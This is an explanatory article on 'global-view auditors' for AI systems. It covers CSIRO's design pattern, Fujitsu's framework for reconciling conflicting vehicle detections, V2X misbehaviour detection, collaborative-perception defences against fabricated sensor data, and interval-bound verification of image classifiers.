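# Global-view auditors for machine-learning models and what they reveal

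## What a global-view auditor is

A global-view auditor is a tool or team that examines records from several AI components or systems together, looks for conflicts between the records, and helps establish which of them was wrong. The term belongs to the engineering side of "responsible AI", which tries to turn broad principles such as safety and accountability into features that developers can build. The definition comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which maintains an online catalogue of design patterns for AI systems. Design patterns are reusable solutions to recurring problems in software engineering.

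In CSIRO's *Global View Auditor*, the auditor is a component that collects information from several AI components or systems and checks it for discrepancies. While the systems are running, it can alert a component whose perception is wrong before anyone is harmed. After an accident, it can help identify who is liable. CSIRO also mentions a self-driving car that extends its visibility using what other cars detect, though this is closer to sharing sensor data than to auditing.

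*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws on 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature, which is material that companies and governments publish outside the academic press. It classes the auditor as a product pattern, meaning something an engineer builds into an AI system or the infrastructure around it, rather than a rule for the company or a step in the development process.

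A made-up accident illustrates the problem a global-view auditor addresses. Two self-driving cars collide at a junction while a cyclist is crossing. The first car's record shows the cyclist in the left lane a second before impact, but the second car's record shows no cyclist. Each record is a local view, meaning what one component, system or agent recorded about a situation, and the conflict between them is a discrepancy. An investigator with only the second car's record would have no reason to suspect that a cyclist was there, while one with both records would know that something is wrong with at least one of them, but not yet which.

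In March 2022, Lu, Zhu and colleagues called the global-view auditor a "cross-system auditor" in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*. By September, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) had switched to "global-view auditor" and stressed that conflicting data make it hard to say who is liable. Both 2022 versions compare separate AI systems. The 2023 catalogue adds components inside a single system, so an auditor can also compare a car's camera with its radar. The catalogue cites a demonstration by Fujitsu researchers in which vehicles compare what they detect.

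In their March 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues rated the applicability of eight architectural patterns, and the auditor was the only one they rated "low". Later versions dropped this rating. The paper also listed two drawbacks of the auditor, a risk of privacy breaches and slower performance, but CSIRO's current entry mentions only slower performance. Leaving out the privacy risk seems like a mistake, because an auditor that pools camera footage from several cars holds more information about passers-by than any one car does.

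### From records to a finding

CSIRO gives no algorithm, but the work has a natural order. Most of the difficulty is in the parts that the catalogue covers only with the phrase "identify discrepancies".

The auditor first collects the records. Within one car, this requires only wiring, but between two manufacturers it requires an agreement, a regulator or a court. This may partly explain the "low" rating.

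The auditor then has to match them in time and by object. Clocks drift, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so if the two cars' clocks differ by half a second, the auditor will place one car roughly 7 metres from where it was. The first car may also label the cyclist "object 17" and the second "object 4", each with a position relative to its own bumper. The auditor has to convert both positions to a common map before it can decide that both labels refer to the same person. A bad match can create a false discrepancy or hide a real one.

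The auditor can only now compare its sources. Two sensors almost never return identical numbers, so someone has to set a tolerance for how far apart two speed readings may be before they count as a conflict. The tolerance must be loose enough to avoid constant alarms but tight enough to catch real faults. Missing objects need separate treatment. If a lorry blocked the second car's view of a cyclist, the cyclist's absence from that car's record is not evidence of a fault. The auditor can recognise this only if it knows what each source could detect.

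Judging which source is wrong is the hardest part. If two sources disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and possibly both. To tell which, the auditor needs ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the systems under audit, for example from skid marks or street-camera footage. Without it, the auditor can fall back on a consensus estimate, which it computes from the conflicting reports.

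Lu and colleagues describe how such a rule might work in a related pattern, the "multi-model decision-maker", where several models perform the same task. The designer can take the majority answer, accept an answer only when all the models agree, or let a person review the outputs and decide. An auditor could use any of these rules, but a majority vote can fail when there is a shared error, the same mistake in several sources. If two of three cars run the same detection software and both miss a cyclist, a majority rule discards the third car's correct detection. If all three cars had missed the cyclist, the auditor would have had no discrepancy to find.

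Finally, the auditor alerts a system or reports to a human, and the two differ mostly in how much time the auditor has. The one drawback CSIRO still lists is that processing information from many places, some of it conflicting, takes longer. The delay hardly matters to an investigator working after the accident, but it may make an alert too late, because the car, at 50 kilometres an hour, moves another 14 metres in the second an auditor spends reconciling two records.

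CSIRO lists two benefits to weigh against this drawback, accountability and traceability. The two are much the same, since both depend on the auditor gathering information from every system involved. If one manufacturer refuses to hand over its records, both benefits shrink. CSIRO also argues for these benefits without measuring them. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they still planned to validate the usefulness and effectiveness of the catalogue in industrial projects.

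### Where the records come from

An auditor can compare only data that the systems have kept. The catalogue therefore pairs the auditor with a recorder, which the 2022 papers call an "ethical black box" and the website now calls an "RAI black box" (for "responsible AI"). The recorder is modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. According to CSIRO's *RAI Black Box*, it continuously records sensor data, the system's internal status, its decisions, the behaviour of both the system and its human operator, and the effects. Each entry includes the time and location needed for the matching step.

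The breadth of that list matters. If the second car's recorder stored only the objects its software had detected, it would have no entry for the missed cyclist, and nobody could tell a software failure from an empty road. If the recorder also kept the raw camera frames, an investigator could find the cyclist in them, which would point to the detection software and rule out the lens.

Such a recorder does not have to be tamper-proof. In March 2022 Lu and colleagues wrote that operators need to keep the data in an immutable log, one that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, for instance on a blockchain (a ledger copied across many computers so that no single party can quietly rewrite it). CSIRO has since relaxed this requirement and lets the designer choose between storage options that include an immutable log and ordinary cloud storage. For disputes between companies the immutable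 log looks better, because each side has a motive to edit the record. But immutability protects a record only from the moment it is written, so a false detection that enters the log stays there.

CSIRO's examples of recorders are mostly research proposals. The RoBoTIPS project aims to develop an ethical black box for social robots so that people can get an explanation of what a robot did. Two others, by Falco and colleagues, propose independent audits of highly automated systems and an audit trail for automotive data and software, with records spread over many computers. CSIRO names privacy as the drawback, since a recorder might collect sensitive data.

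European law will soon require records of this general kind. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites Articles 11, 12 and 18 of the EU AI Act, which require comprehensive technical documentation and archived performance logs for high-risk systems. These include AI used in fields such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement, healthcare, hiring and education. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

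The documentation and logging duties that Verma and colleagues describe are of limited help to a global-view auditor because they apply to one system at a time. A provider could meet them in full and still keep logs whose clocks, object labels and coordinates don't match any other provider's. Many companies also have poor documentation and lack effective logging, which Verma and colleagues count among the main organisational obstacles to any AI audit.

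### Attribution is not yet liability

An auditor can attribute a failure to the component, agent or step that caused it. CSIRO goes too far in describing the auditor as identifying liability, which is a legal question about who must answer for the damage. Getting from attribution to liability takes several further steps.

In the cyclist example, even if street-camera footage confirms that the second car's detector missed a person who was there, we still don't know whether that error caused the collision. The car's brakes may have been so worn that it would have hit the other car anyway. In their 2022 roadmap, Lu and colleagues list "why-because" analysis, a separate technique that accident investigators use to work out the causes of an event.

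Even if the causal link is established, a comparison of sensor records does not show whether the detector came from a supplier, the manufacturer installed an outdated version, the owner skipped an update, or the person in the driving seat had a duty to watch the road. Other parts of the catalogue cover some of this. Lu and colleagues describe a "bill of materials registry", a machine-readable list of every component in a system with its supplier and version, and a "co-versioning registry", which ties the model in the car to the exact data and settings that produced it. With these, an investigator can trace a faulty component to the company that made it and the dataset used to train it. Who pays then depends on the applicable law and the contracts between the parties.

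It also matters who runs the audit. Verma and colleagues define an audit as systematic, independent and based on evidence. They report that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. An internal team may be enough to audit a camera and a radar in one car, but when two manufacturers' cars collide, neither company can expect the other to accept its engineers as auditors.

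### Three "known uses" that do not fit

Each pattern in the catalogue comes with known uses, which Lu and colleagues gathered from their literature review and a manual search. CSIRO lists three for the global-view auditor, but none of them meets CSIRO's own definition of one. They are FG-AI4H, which CSIRO describes as an audit platform for AI models in healthcare; Seclea, a company that sells audit tools; and a scheme from the chipmaker NVIDIA for auditing deep-learning models.

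The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and the World Health Organization ran FG-AI4H, a focus group on AI for health, from July 2018 until 30 September 2023. Its successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, continues the work. According to ITU's page *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, the group aimed to create a standardised framework for assessing AI methods that support diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions. The group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, describes the platform it built as a running proof of concept with six packages. The auditing package tests a model's interpretation, bias, uncertainty and robustness, and uses questionnaires for ethical and governance matters. Nine of the group's topic groups, including dermatology, malaria and radiology,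 took part in trial audits, which ITU says were partly meant to teach each group to check its own tool against technical, clinical and regulatory requirements.

Each audit therefore covered a single tool. The platform also supports benchmarking, which compares several models' scores but does not work out which of two systems is wrong when their records of the same patient conflict. The platform's closest feature to a global view is its training package, which lets hospitals train a shared model without moving their data. CSIRO suggests that an auditor could be useful in such a setting, but ITU presents the package as a way to protect privacy and does not mention comparing the outputs of the participants' models.

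Seclea is a spinout from Royal Holloway, University of London. According to Royal Holloway, its platform aims to track, document and validate every action in the design, development and deployment of an AI application. The platform plugs into a client's existing machine-learning pipeline, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Seclea*. Based on these descriptions, it resembles a recorder more than an auditor, because it produces a history of one application that an auditor could later use as one of its sources.

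NVIDIA's scheme is the most instructive of those that don't fit the definition. It tests a single image classifier against specifications, which are conditions that a model must meet over a stated range of inputs. It involves no second system and no conflicting records. Someone might still call the result a global view because the tester learns how the model behaves across a whole range of inputs, not just on a handful of test images.

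The name therefore covers two practices. In the first, the auditor has a global view across sources and looks for conflicts between what several components or systems report about the same event. In the second, the auditor has a global view across inputs and looks for the regions where one model fails. CSIRO defines only the first practice but includes the second in its list of known uses without comment.

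An auditor that compares sources can flag a problem before anyone knows the correct answer, because a conflict between sources is enough to show that something is wrong. However, it needs at least two sources and cannot detect an error they share. An auditor that tests one model across its inputs does not need a second system, but it does need a standard of correctness, either a written specification or a set of labelled examples. It will miss any fault that falls outside that standard or outside the range of inputs it covers.

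## Vehicles that compare what they detect

The global-view auditor takes its name from a demonstration that San Miguel, Naseer and Inakoshi of Fujitsu Laboratories of Europe published in July 2020. *Putting Accountability of AI Systems into Practice* describes a Global-view Accountability Framework that receives reports from two or more AI systems, looks for conflicts and tries to correct them before they cause harm. The researchers also had factories and home automation in mind, but their demonstration dealt with cars and car insurance.

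The framework has six components. An Information Collector receives the reports and converts them to a common format. A Conflict Auditor compares them and, when it finds a discrepancy, calculates a consensus estimate, which Fujitsu calls Global Information (GI). A Confidence Score Generator rates each vehicle's reports, and the ratings determine how much each report counts in the estimate. A GI Activator sends the estimate to any vehicle that reported something different or nothing at all. A Historical Data Store keeps everything the framework has received, processed and sent, and a Report Generator lets outsiders retrieve it.

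The data store and the report generator mainly serve the insurer. After a crash, a claims handler can look up what each vehicle detected and did at any moment. The framework can also draft an accident statement and, if the driver agrees, send it to the insurance company. San Miguel and colleagues leave the claims handler to decide who was responsible.

### The pedestrian at the junction

In the simulated demonstration, four cars and a van are travelling near a junction where a pedestrian wants to cross the main road. Car 2 cannot detect the pedestrian because cars 1 and 4 are in the way, so the framework sends it a position for the pedestrian based on the other vehicles' reports. This is the framework's most obviously useful function, but it helps car 2 only if the position is right.

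Shortly before the accident, three vehicles report where the pedestrian is. They agree on the y coordinate and disagree on x. The van reports 650, car 1 reports 400 and car 3 reports 600. The true value is 600, so car 3 is right and the other two are wrong. No vehicle has any history yet, so all three reports count equally and the framework takes their average:

(650 + 400 + 600) ÷ 3 = 550

It then sends every vehicle 550 as the pedestrian's position. Car 1's error shrinks from 200 to 50. The van's error stays at 50, now on the other side of the pedestrian. Car 3, which had the correct position, ends up off by 50. The average error falls from 83 to 50, but no vehicle is left with the correct position, and none had detected anyone at 550. The accident still happens, and San Miguel and colleagues present it as one that the framework could not have avoided.

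The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, would have been 600. A bad report shifts the mean in proportion to how far out it is, but affects the median only by which side of the middle it falls on. If car 1 had reported 4 instead of 400, the mean would have dropped to 418 and the median would still have been 600.

But the median was correct here only by luck, because one of the two wrong reports was too high and the other too low. A median is sure to stay within the range of the correct reports only when more than half of the reports are correct. If a shared error had led car 1 and the van to both report 400, the three reports would have been 400, 400 and 600. The mean would then be 467 and the median 400, so both would be pulled toward the wrong majority, and the median would be further from the truth than the mean.

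### Scores that reward agreement

San Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of 550 is wrong. They attribute the error to the framework being in its initial stage and expect the confidence scores to correct it after several rounds. Every vehicle starts with the maximum score of 1. After each audit, the framework updates the scores using each vehicle's history, a majority vote and a "closest neighbour" rule that gives more weight to values close to each other. This works in the demonstration. Car 3 is closest to 550, so it keeps its score or gains slightly, while the van and car 1 lose some of theirs.

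If the reports are 400, 400 and 600, and 600 is correct, the same procedure penalizes the wrong vehicle. Car 3 loses trust because it is 133 away from the mean, while the other two are only 67 away. If its score fell to 0.5 and the framework weighted the reports by score, the next estimate would be 440, even further from 600. At a score of 0.1, it would be about 410. A reputation built this way measures how often a vehicle agrees with the others, which reflects accuracy only if most of the others are usually right.

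There is also a problem with the formula. As printed, it divides the sum of score × value by

m − Σ(1 − score × value)

where m is the number of vehicles reporting, and the sum covers only the vehicles whose score is not 1. When every score is 1, the sum is empty and the formula gives the ordinary mean. If car 1's score drops to 0.5 in the original example, the top of the fraction is 650 + 200 + 600 = 1,450 and the bottom is 3 − (1 − 200) = 202. The pedestrian would then be at about 7.

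The formula most likely contains a misprint. If we remove "× value" from the denominator, it becomes 3 − (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, which is the sum of the three scores. The formula is then a weighted mean, the sum of score times value divided by the sum of the scores, and it gives a sensible 580. This correction is an inference, because San Miguel and colleagues work through only the case where every score is 1.

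Even with the corrected formula, the estimate recovers slowly, because a weighted mean still gives a bad source some weight. If the scores of the van and car 1 both fell to 0.5, the estimate would be 562.5, and at 0.1 it would be only 587.5.

Reputation is an old idea in vehicle networks. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) groups it with voting under "trust-based" detection and says that these systems often rely on other detectors for their input. Fujitsu's scores come only from comparing the vehicles with each other, so the system could not detect that the majority was wrong.

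Penalties can also backfire when sensors are noisy. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) tried lowering a sender's trust score whenever its declared position looked implausible, but abandoned this during tuning because noise made the check reject some honest reports and lower their senders' scores. The final version drops the suspicious report and leaves the sender's score alone. Fujitsu might have run into the same problem with real sensors, but San Miguel and colleagues report only simulations and describe a real-world trial as a plan.

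### Checks in the car and checks at a central authority

Engineers who work on connected vehicles had been studying a similar problem under the name "misbehaviour detection". Connected cars regularly broadcast their position, speed and heading to nearby vehicles in digitally signed messages. The signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it can't show that the position in the message is true. 5GAA (2022), an industry association for connected cars, counts any transmission of incorrect data as misbehaviour, whether it is deliberate or accidental, such as when a GPS receiver is broken.

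The receiving car makes the first check for false messages. ETSI (2023), the European telecommunications standards body, lists tests for onboard detectors that look for inconsistent speeds, positions and accelerations. The car can often run these checks without a second observer. It can reject a message if the sender's declared position is too far away for its radio signal to have arrived, or if the declared distance doesn't match the distance estimated from the signal.

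A car that finds something wrong can report it to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which collects reports from many vehicles. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2023, revised January 2026) specifies how cars in Europe should do this. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) sets out a common report format. The authority is close to a global-view auditor in CSIRO's sense, but it receives mostly reports of suspected misbehaviour, whereas Fujitsu's framework receives everything each vehicle perceives.

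The authority can notice when many vehicles report the same sender, which no single car can do. In the American design described in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), a growing number of reports triggers an investigation, and the authority can revoke the sender's credentials if it confirms the misbehaviour. It must first establish that the reports concern the same device. Cars use changing pseudonyms to protect their drivers' privacy, which deliberately makes this matching harder, so the authority must work with the bodies that issue the pseudonyms and register the devices.

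Europe was slower to decide what should happen after detection. According to *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020), neither ETSI's standards nor the European Commission's certificate policy at the time included a way to revoke a vehicle's certificates. Cars could also obtain many certificates in advance, so a misbehaving car could have kept using them for some time after the authority identified it. Revocation is a harsh response to a faulty sensor, and 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the problem, with software updates as one option.

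Comparing vehicles may not always work better than checking them one at a time. *Stacking Ensemble Models for Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Networks* cites a simulation study by Clavijo-Herrera and colleagues in which simple threshold checks were more accurate than cooperative ones. This result may depend as much on the simulated attacks as on the methods. A car that broadcasts random positions appears to jump around the map, which a receiver can notice without help from other cars.

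Attackers can also exploit cooperation. In a "Sybil attack", one device pretends to be several vehicles, which is an easy way to create the wrong majority in the 400, 400, 600 example. *Stacking Ensemble Models* reports that a machine-learning detector by Kamel and colleagues identifies such attacks with 92.5% accuracy. Any auditor that counts votes would need something similar, because taking a mean or median doesn't reveal whether three reports came from three cars or from one car using three identities.

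### How well misbehaviour detectors do in simulation

*VeReMi* (2018) was the first public dataset on which researchers could compare their detectors. It consists of simulated message logs and, according to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), originally covered five ways of falsifying a position. A successor, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 attacks and covers city and motorway driving.

Results on such data look better than they would on a road, because the simulations contain so many attackers. The version used for *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) has 19 types of attack, and 30% of its vehicles misbehave. If a detector caught 90% of misbehaving vehicles and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, about 93 in 100 of its alarms on this data would be correct. If only one vehicle in a thousand misbehaved, about 3 in 100 would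 be correct, and a central authority that revoked certificates based on those alarms would mostly disconnect innocent drivers.

Real records also have gaps. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed up to 20% of the values from VeReMi records and tested a detector meant to run on a computer near the road. With 20% of the data missing at random, it classified 82% of the records correctly when misbehaving cars kept broadcasting one fixed position, and 92% when they broadcast random positions. It handled missing data better than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. But it was highly vulnerable to attackers who exploited the gaps, so an auditor can't treat missing data as harmless.

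*CATS* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with simulations of Berlin and Boston that had more than 27,000 connected vehicles on the road at any moment. In one setting, 2.5% of the vehicles had a bad sensor and another 2.5% were attackers. The CATS method let through 257 times fewer bad messages than an existing reputation system tuned to catch them, but it discarded about three times as many good messages as that system did when tuned to keep them. This seems worthwhile if other cars will repeat the lost information a moment later, but not if the discarded message was the only warning of a pedestrian.

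### Comparing empty space as well as objects

Another gap in Fujitsu's formula is that it counts only the vehicles that report a position, so it ignores a car with a clear view of an empty road. If one car reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, no conflicting value would enter the calculation. An auditor can detect such a false object only if it has data on which areas each vehicle could see and found empty.

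Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, built a check around this information. They were studying collaborative perception, in which cars share sensor data or lists of detected objects so that each can see further than its own sensors allow. An attacker who controls one car can use the shared data to add a false object or hide a real one. Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), works in three steps:

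1. Each car uses its LiDAR, a laser scanner, to draw a map of the road that marks every area as occupied, free or unknown. Areas hidden behind other vehicles count as unknown.
2. The cars exchange maps. Each car shifts moving objects to allow for the time since the other cars made their scans, then looks for areas that one car marks as occupied and another as free. It drops the conflicting areas from the combined map unless its own scanner covers them, because it trusts its own data.
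3. The car compares the combined map with the objects that the shared perception system has detected. A detected object in free space suggests that someone has inserted it, and an occupied area with no detected object suggests that someone has removed one.

The "unknown" label keeps a blocked view, such as the one behind the lorry, from counting as a contradiction.

Zhang and colleagues tested CAD on 300 simulated scenarios for each type of attack, with three to five connected cars in each. In the abstract, they report that it detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but their breakdown shows lower detection rates, between 81% and 84%, for the attacks they designed. When they counted every perception error in a scan, including errors not caused by attacks, CAD found about 80% to 85% of the false objects but only 38% to 43% of the missing ones. Many of the missing objects were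 beyond the range of the maps.

The tests also give a rough measure of how much the other cars contribute. Zhang and colleagues calculated how well a car would do with only its own map if an attacker made the other cars' maps useless. Detection of false objects inserted into raw laser data fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, and detection of removed objects fell from 38.0% to 24.0%. Across the five attacks they compared, the other cars' maps added between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is useful, but most detections come from a car checking the shared result against its own scanner.

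Pedestrians are harder to check than vehicles because they are small. CAD detected 78.4% of inserted pedestrians and 38.2% of removed ones, with false-alarm rates of about 14%. The paper appears to have swapped the labels for detections and false alarms, since only the reading given here fits its remark that false alarms were about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles. Fujitsu's example, a pedestrian at a junction, is therefore one of the cases where comparing what vehicles detect works least well.

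Some of the evidence comes from real cars. Zhang and colleagues drove three Lincoln MKZs around Mcity, a mock town in Michigan for testing vehicles, recorded eight scenarios and inserted false data into the recordings. In one scenario, the attacker placed a fake vehicle in the victim's blind spot, and CAD caught it because another car's sensors showed that the space was empty. In another, the attacker hid a real vehicle that the victim's own scanner had picked up, and CAD gave a warning 2.1 seconds before a potential collision. However, eight staged scenarios at a closed site provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

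Another way to handle conflicting detections is to represent them as uncertainty. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) divide the road into a grid and calculate the probability that each cell is occupied, starting at 50%. Only vehicles that can see a cell update its probability, using Bayes' rule and the reliability of their sensors. In a roundabout scenario that combined simulation with a real vehicle, sharing data between six vehicles raised the share of occupied cells detected from 0.82 to 0.94. The study left out the network that would carry the messages.

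The grid would never put Fujitsu's pedestrian at 550, where no vehicle had detected anyone, but it could miss the pedestrian altogether. Suppose that all three vehicles can see all three reported positions, and that each vehicle is right about any cell 90% of the time. One vehicle then reports each position as occupied while the other two report it as free, so the probability that it is occupied falls to 10%. The designer would have to make the car slow down for a 10% chance of a person, or blur the positions enough for the reports to overlap. Antonopoulos and colleagues do allow for enlarging detected objects to cover measurement error, but the objects would have to be enlarged a lot to cover an error as large as car 1's.

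Their calculation also assumes that the observations are independent. If three such vehicles all report a cell as free, the calculated probability that it is occupied drops to about 0.14%. That would be justified if their errors were unrelated. If they share an error, the second and third reports add almost no information, so the system's high confidence is unjustified.

### One false report among many true ones

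An attacker can make a left turn dangerous by hiding one oncoming car while reporting everything else correctly. This creates a difficulty for any method that gives each vehicle a single reputation.

In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) went beyond a single score by estimating trust in each tracked object as well as in each vehicle. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* that MATE still pools a vehicle's reports about different objects, so correct reports can offset a false one.

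A simplified example shows why. These systems often calculate trust as the number of correct reports divided by all reports, after adding one imaginary correct report and one imaginary false one. If a car reports 19 real objects and the same false one in each of ten scans, its pooled trust is 191 ÷ 202, or 0.95. Watching it for ten times as long leaves the result at 0.95, because the ratio of correct to false reports stays the same. If the auditor scores the false object separately, its trust after ten scans is 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08.

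Liu and colleagues' system, SABER, keeps separate accounts of this kind. It looks for recurring contradictions about nearby objects, since most unintentional errors are brief and concern distant objects. When it finds one, it opens an account for that vehicle and that object and compares the vehicle's reports with what the other vehicles observe. Overall trust in the vehicle cannot exceed its lowest account.

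They compared SABER with MATE, ROBOSAC and LUCIA on 688 cases from OPV2V, the simulated dataset that Zhang and colleagues had adapted. ROBOSAC checks how well whole sets of detections agree, while LUCIA compares feature maps, the intermediate data that the cars' neural networks produce. The table covers attacks on a single object, and each cell gives the percentage of attackers flagged, followed by the percentage of innocent vehicles flagged.

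| Method | Object lists: object removed | Object lists: object added | Feature maps: object removed | Feature maps: object added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | 90.3 / 3.5 | 100 / 5.6 | 85.9 / 1.3 | 87.6 / 1.4 |
| MATE | 97.2 / 14.5 | 11.4 / 10.1 | 94.7 / 26.0 | 34.3 / 20.7 |
| LUCIA | not tested | not tested | 30.0 / 27.7 | 27.1 / 27.4 |
| ROBOSAC | not tested | not tested | 3.9 / 3.5 | 1.9 / 1.9 |

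MATE catches more removals than SABER but flags many more innocent vehicles. It flags more than a fifth of them before any attack begins. It does badly on added objects, partly because it counts the attacker's own reports as evidence that the object exists. In the feature-map columns, which use a single attack technique, LUCIA flags innocent vehicles about as often as attackers, but against a different removal technique it caught more attackers than SABER (90.9% to 85.9%).

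SABER, by Liu and colleagues, never uses a vehicle's own reports when working out what that vehicle should have seen. When they removed this rule and kept the same alarm threshold, detection of added objects fell from 100% to zero. Part of that drop came from a change in the scale of the scores, but even with a new threshold, the version without the rule raised more false alarms. The same concern applies directly to Fujitsu's framework, because its average includes every vehicle's own report and so partly compares each vehicle with itself.

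Small errors are harder to catch than missing or invented objects. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) found that existing checks flagged fewer than 13% of small shifts in an object's position. Their own check, which concentrates on the objects that matter most for driving, caught 58% to 84% with a 5% false-alarm rate. Their data included simulations and real-world recordings from the V2X-Real dataset. Qingzhao Zhang co-wrote this study, the CAD paper and the SABER paper, which means much of this evidence comes from closely connected researchers testing their own defences.

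SABER also can't settle a disagreement between two equally trusted vehicles. Liu and colleagues accept that the conflict may stay ambiguous if the only witnesses are the attacker and one innocent vehicle. The two cars that disagreed about a cyclist would have the same problem, which better statistics can't solve without a third witness.

### The cost in time

The cars have to compare their maps while moving. CAD takes 92 milliseconds in total, just under the 100 milliseconds between laser scans. Sending the maps takes about 10 milliseconds and comparing them about 15, so most of the time is spent turning each scan into a map. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.3 metres in 92 milliseconds, which seems acceptable.

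Matching the scans in time matters more, because a delay of a tenth of a second can make accurate scans from two cars appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues delayed scans by 100 milliseconds with a probability of one half to imitate poor synchronisation. Without its correction for moving objects, CAD detected only 35% of added objects and 15% of removed ones at a false-alarm rate below 5%. With the correction, it detected 60% and 40%.

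Trust-based methods take longer because they wait for a contradiction to recur. In the main SABER tests, each attack lasted ten scans, or about a second at CAD's scanning rate. Detection of false objects in shared object lists rose sharply between seven and ten scans. Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that SABER will catch an attack lasting only one or two scans, or one that keeps switching targets.

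Waiting another second to be sure which vehicle is wrong could use up much of the available warning. In the Mcity recordings, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or emergency stop. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, and it needs roughly 14 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road. If it waited a second before braking, it would have only 7 metres left. A car in that position should brake as soon as it finds the conflict and work out which vehicle was wrong afterwards.

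## One image classifier tested across a range of inputs

When auditors test a single image classifier, they have no second source to compare it with, so they have to check it against a specification. Most testers run the classifier on a set of photographs and count the mistakes, but this doesn't test inputs that fall between those photographs. A classifier might detect glasses on a face turned 10 degrees and on the same face turned 20 degrees, but miss them at 15 degrees.

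In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to close these gaps with proofs. Their framework, AuditAI, is the NVIDIA scheme on CSIRO's list of known uses. It aims to show that a classifier gives the right answer at every point in a continuous range. They presented it as a poster at a workshop on socially responsible machine learning, and it is best read as early research.

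In AuditAI, a designer trains the model, and an auditor checks it against a list of specifications and sends it back if it fails. The end user receives a "spec-sheet" with the ranges over which the results are supposed to hold.

### Turning a sentence into an interval

Bharadhwaj and colleagues call each specification a "unit test", after the small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. One of their examples is a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. The specification is that its answer stays the same while the face turns less than 30 degrees. If the output f(x) is negative for glasses and positive for no glasses, this becomes

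f(x) × f(x₀) ≥ 0 for every image x with a turn of less than 30°

where x₀ is the same face looking straight ahead. The product is negative only when the two answers differ. A classifier that was wrong about x₀ could pass this test by staying wrong, so in their experiments the researchers required the correct answer throughout.

The condition "a turn of less than 30°" is difficult to work with because a photograph is a grid of pixel values, none of which is an angle. Earlier methods could prove that a classifier's answer stays the same under any small change to the pixels, but turning a face by even 5° changes the pixels far too much for those proofs to apply.

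AuditAI gets the angle from a generative model, a neural network that produces realistic images from a list of numbers called a latent code. Ideally, one of these numbers controls the angle of the face and others control its expression or the lighting. A second network, the encoder, converts a photograph into a latent code. The specification then becomes a range of values for one number.

The auditor could in principle generate every face in the interval and work out what the classifier does with all of them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw two obstacles. The auditor would need a generator that can redraw any face at any angle, and the calculation would become so imprecise as it passed through the pixels that the auditor might certify a turn of only a degree or so.

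AuditAI's proof starts from the latent code instead of the pixels. The classifier and the generative model share an encoder, and the rest of the classifier is a small five-layer network that reads the latent code. The proof covers only those five layers. This makes the proof much easier, but it also means the auditor can't apply AuditAI to an existing classifier without rebuilding that classifier around a generative model.

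The designer trains the shared system on a sum of three penalties:

L = L_task + γ L_spec + δ L_gen

The first is for wrong answers, the second is for answers that the auditor couldn't prove correct over the whole interval, and the third is for a latent space that no longer produces sensible images. The weights γ and δ set the balance between them. AuditAI therefore trains models to pass an audit as well as auditing them. This is reasonable because passing requires a proof. It would be suspicious if the audit were a fixed list of test images, which a model could memorise.

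### Interval bound propagation by hand

The proof uses interval bound propagation. At each layer, the auditor takes the lowest and highest values each input can have and calculates the lowest and highest values each output can have. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, an input interval with centre c and half-width r becomes one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r. The layers in AuditAI then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the auditor applies it to both ends of the interval.

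At the last layer, the auditor subtracts the highest possible score for each rival class from the lowest possible score for the correct class. If every difference is positive, the classifier is correct on every input in the interval.

A made-up network with one input shows how this works and how it fails. Let z be the turn of the face, and let the margin between the correct answer and its only rival be

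ReLU(2z + 1) − ReLU(z) − 0.5

A positive margin means a correct answer. For every z within 0.1 of zero, the first term is between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second is between 0 and 0.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is positive, so the auditor certifies the range.

If the auditor widens the range to 0.2, the first term can fall to 0.6 and the second can rise to 0.2, which gives 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. This certifies nothing, although the classifier is correct over the whole range, with a true minimum of 0.1 at z = −0.2. The calculation went wrong because it combined the lowest value of the first term, at z = −0.2, with the highest value of the second, at z = 0.2, and a face can't be turned both ways at once.

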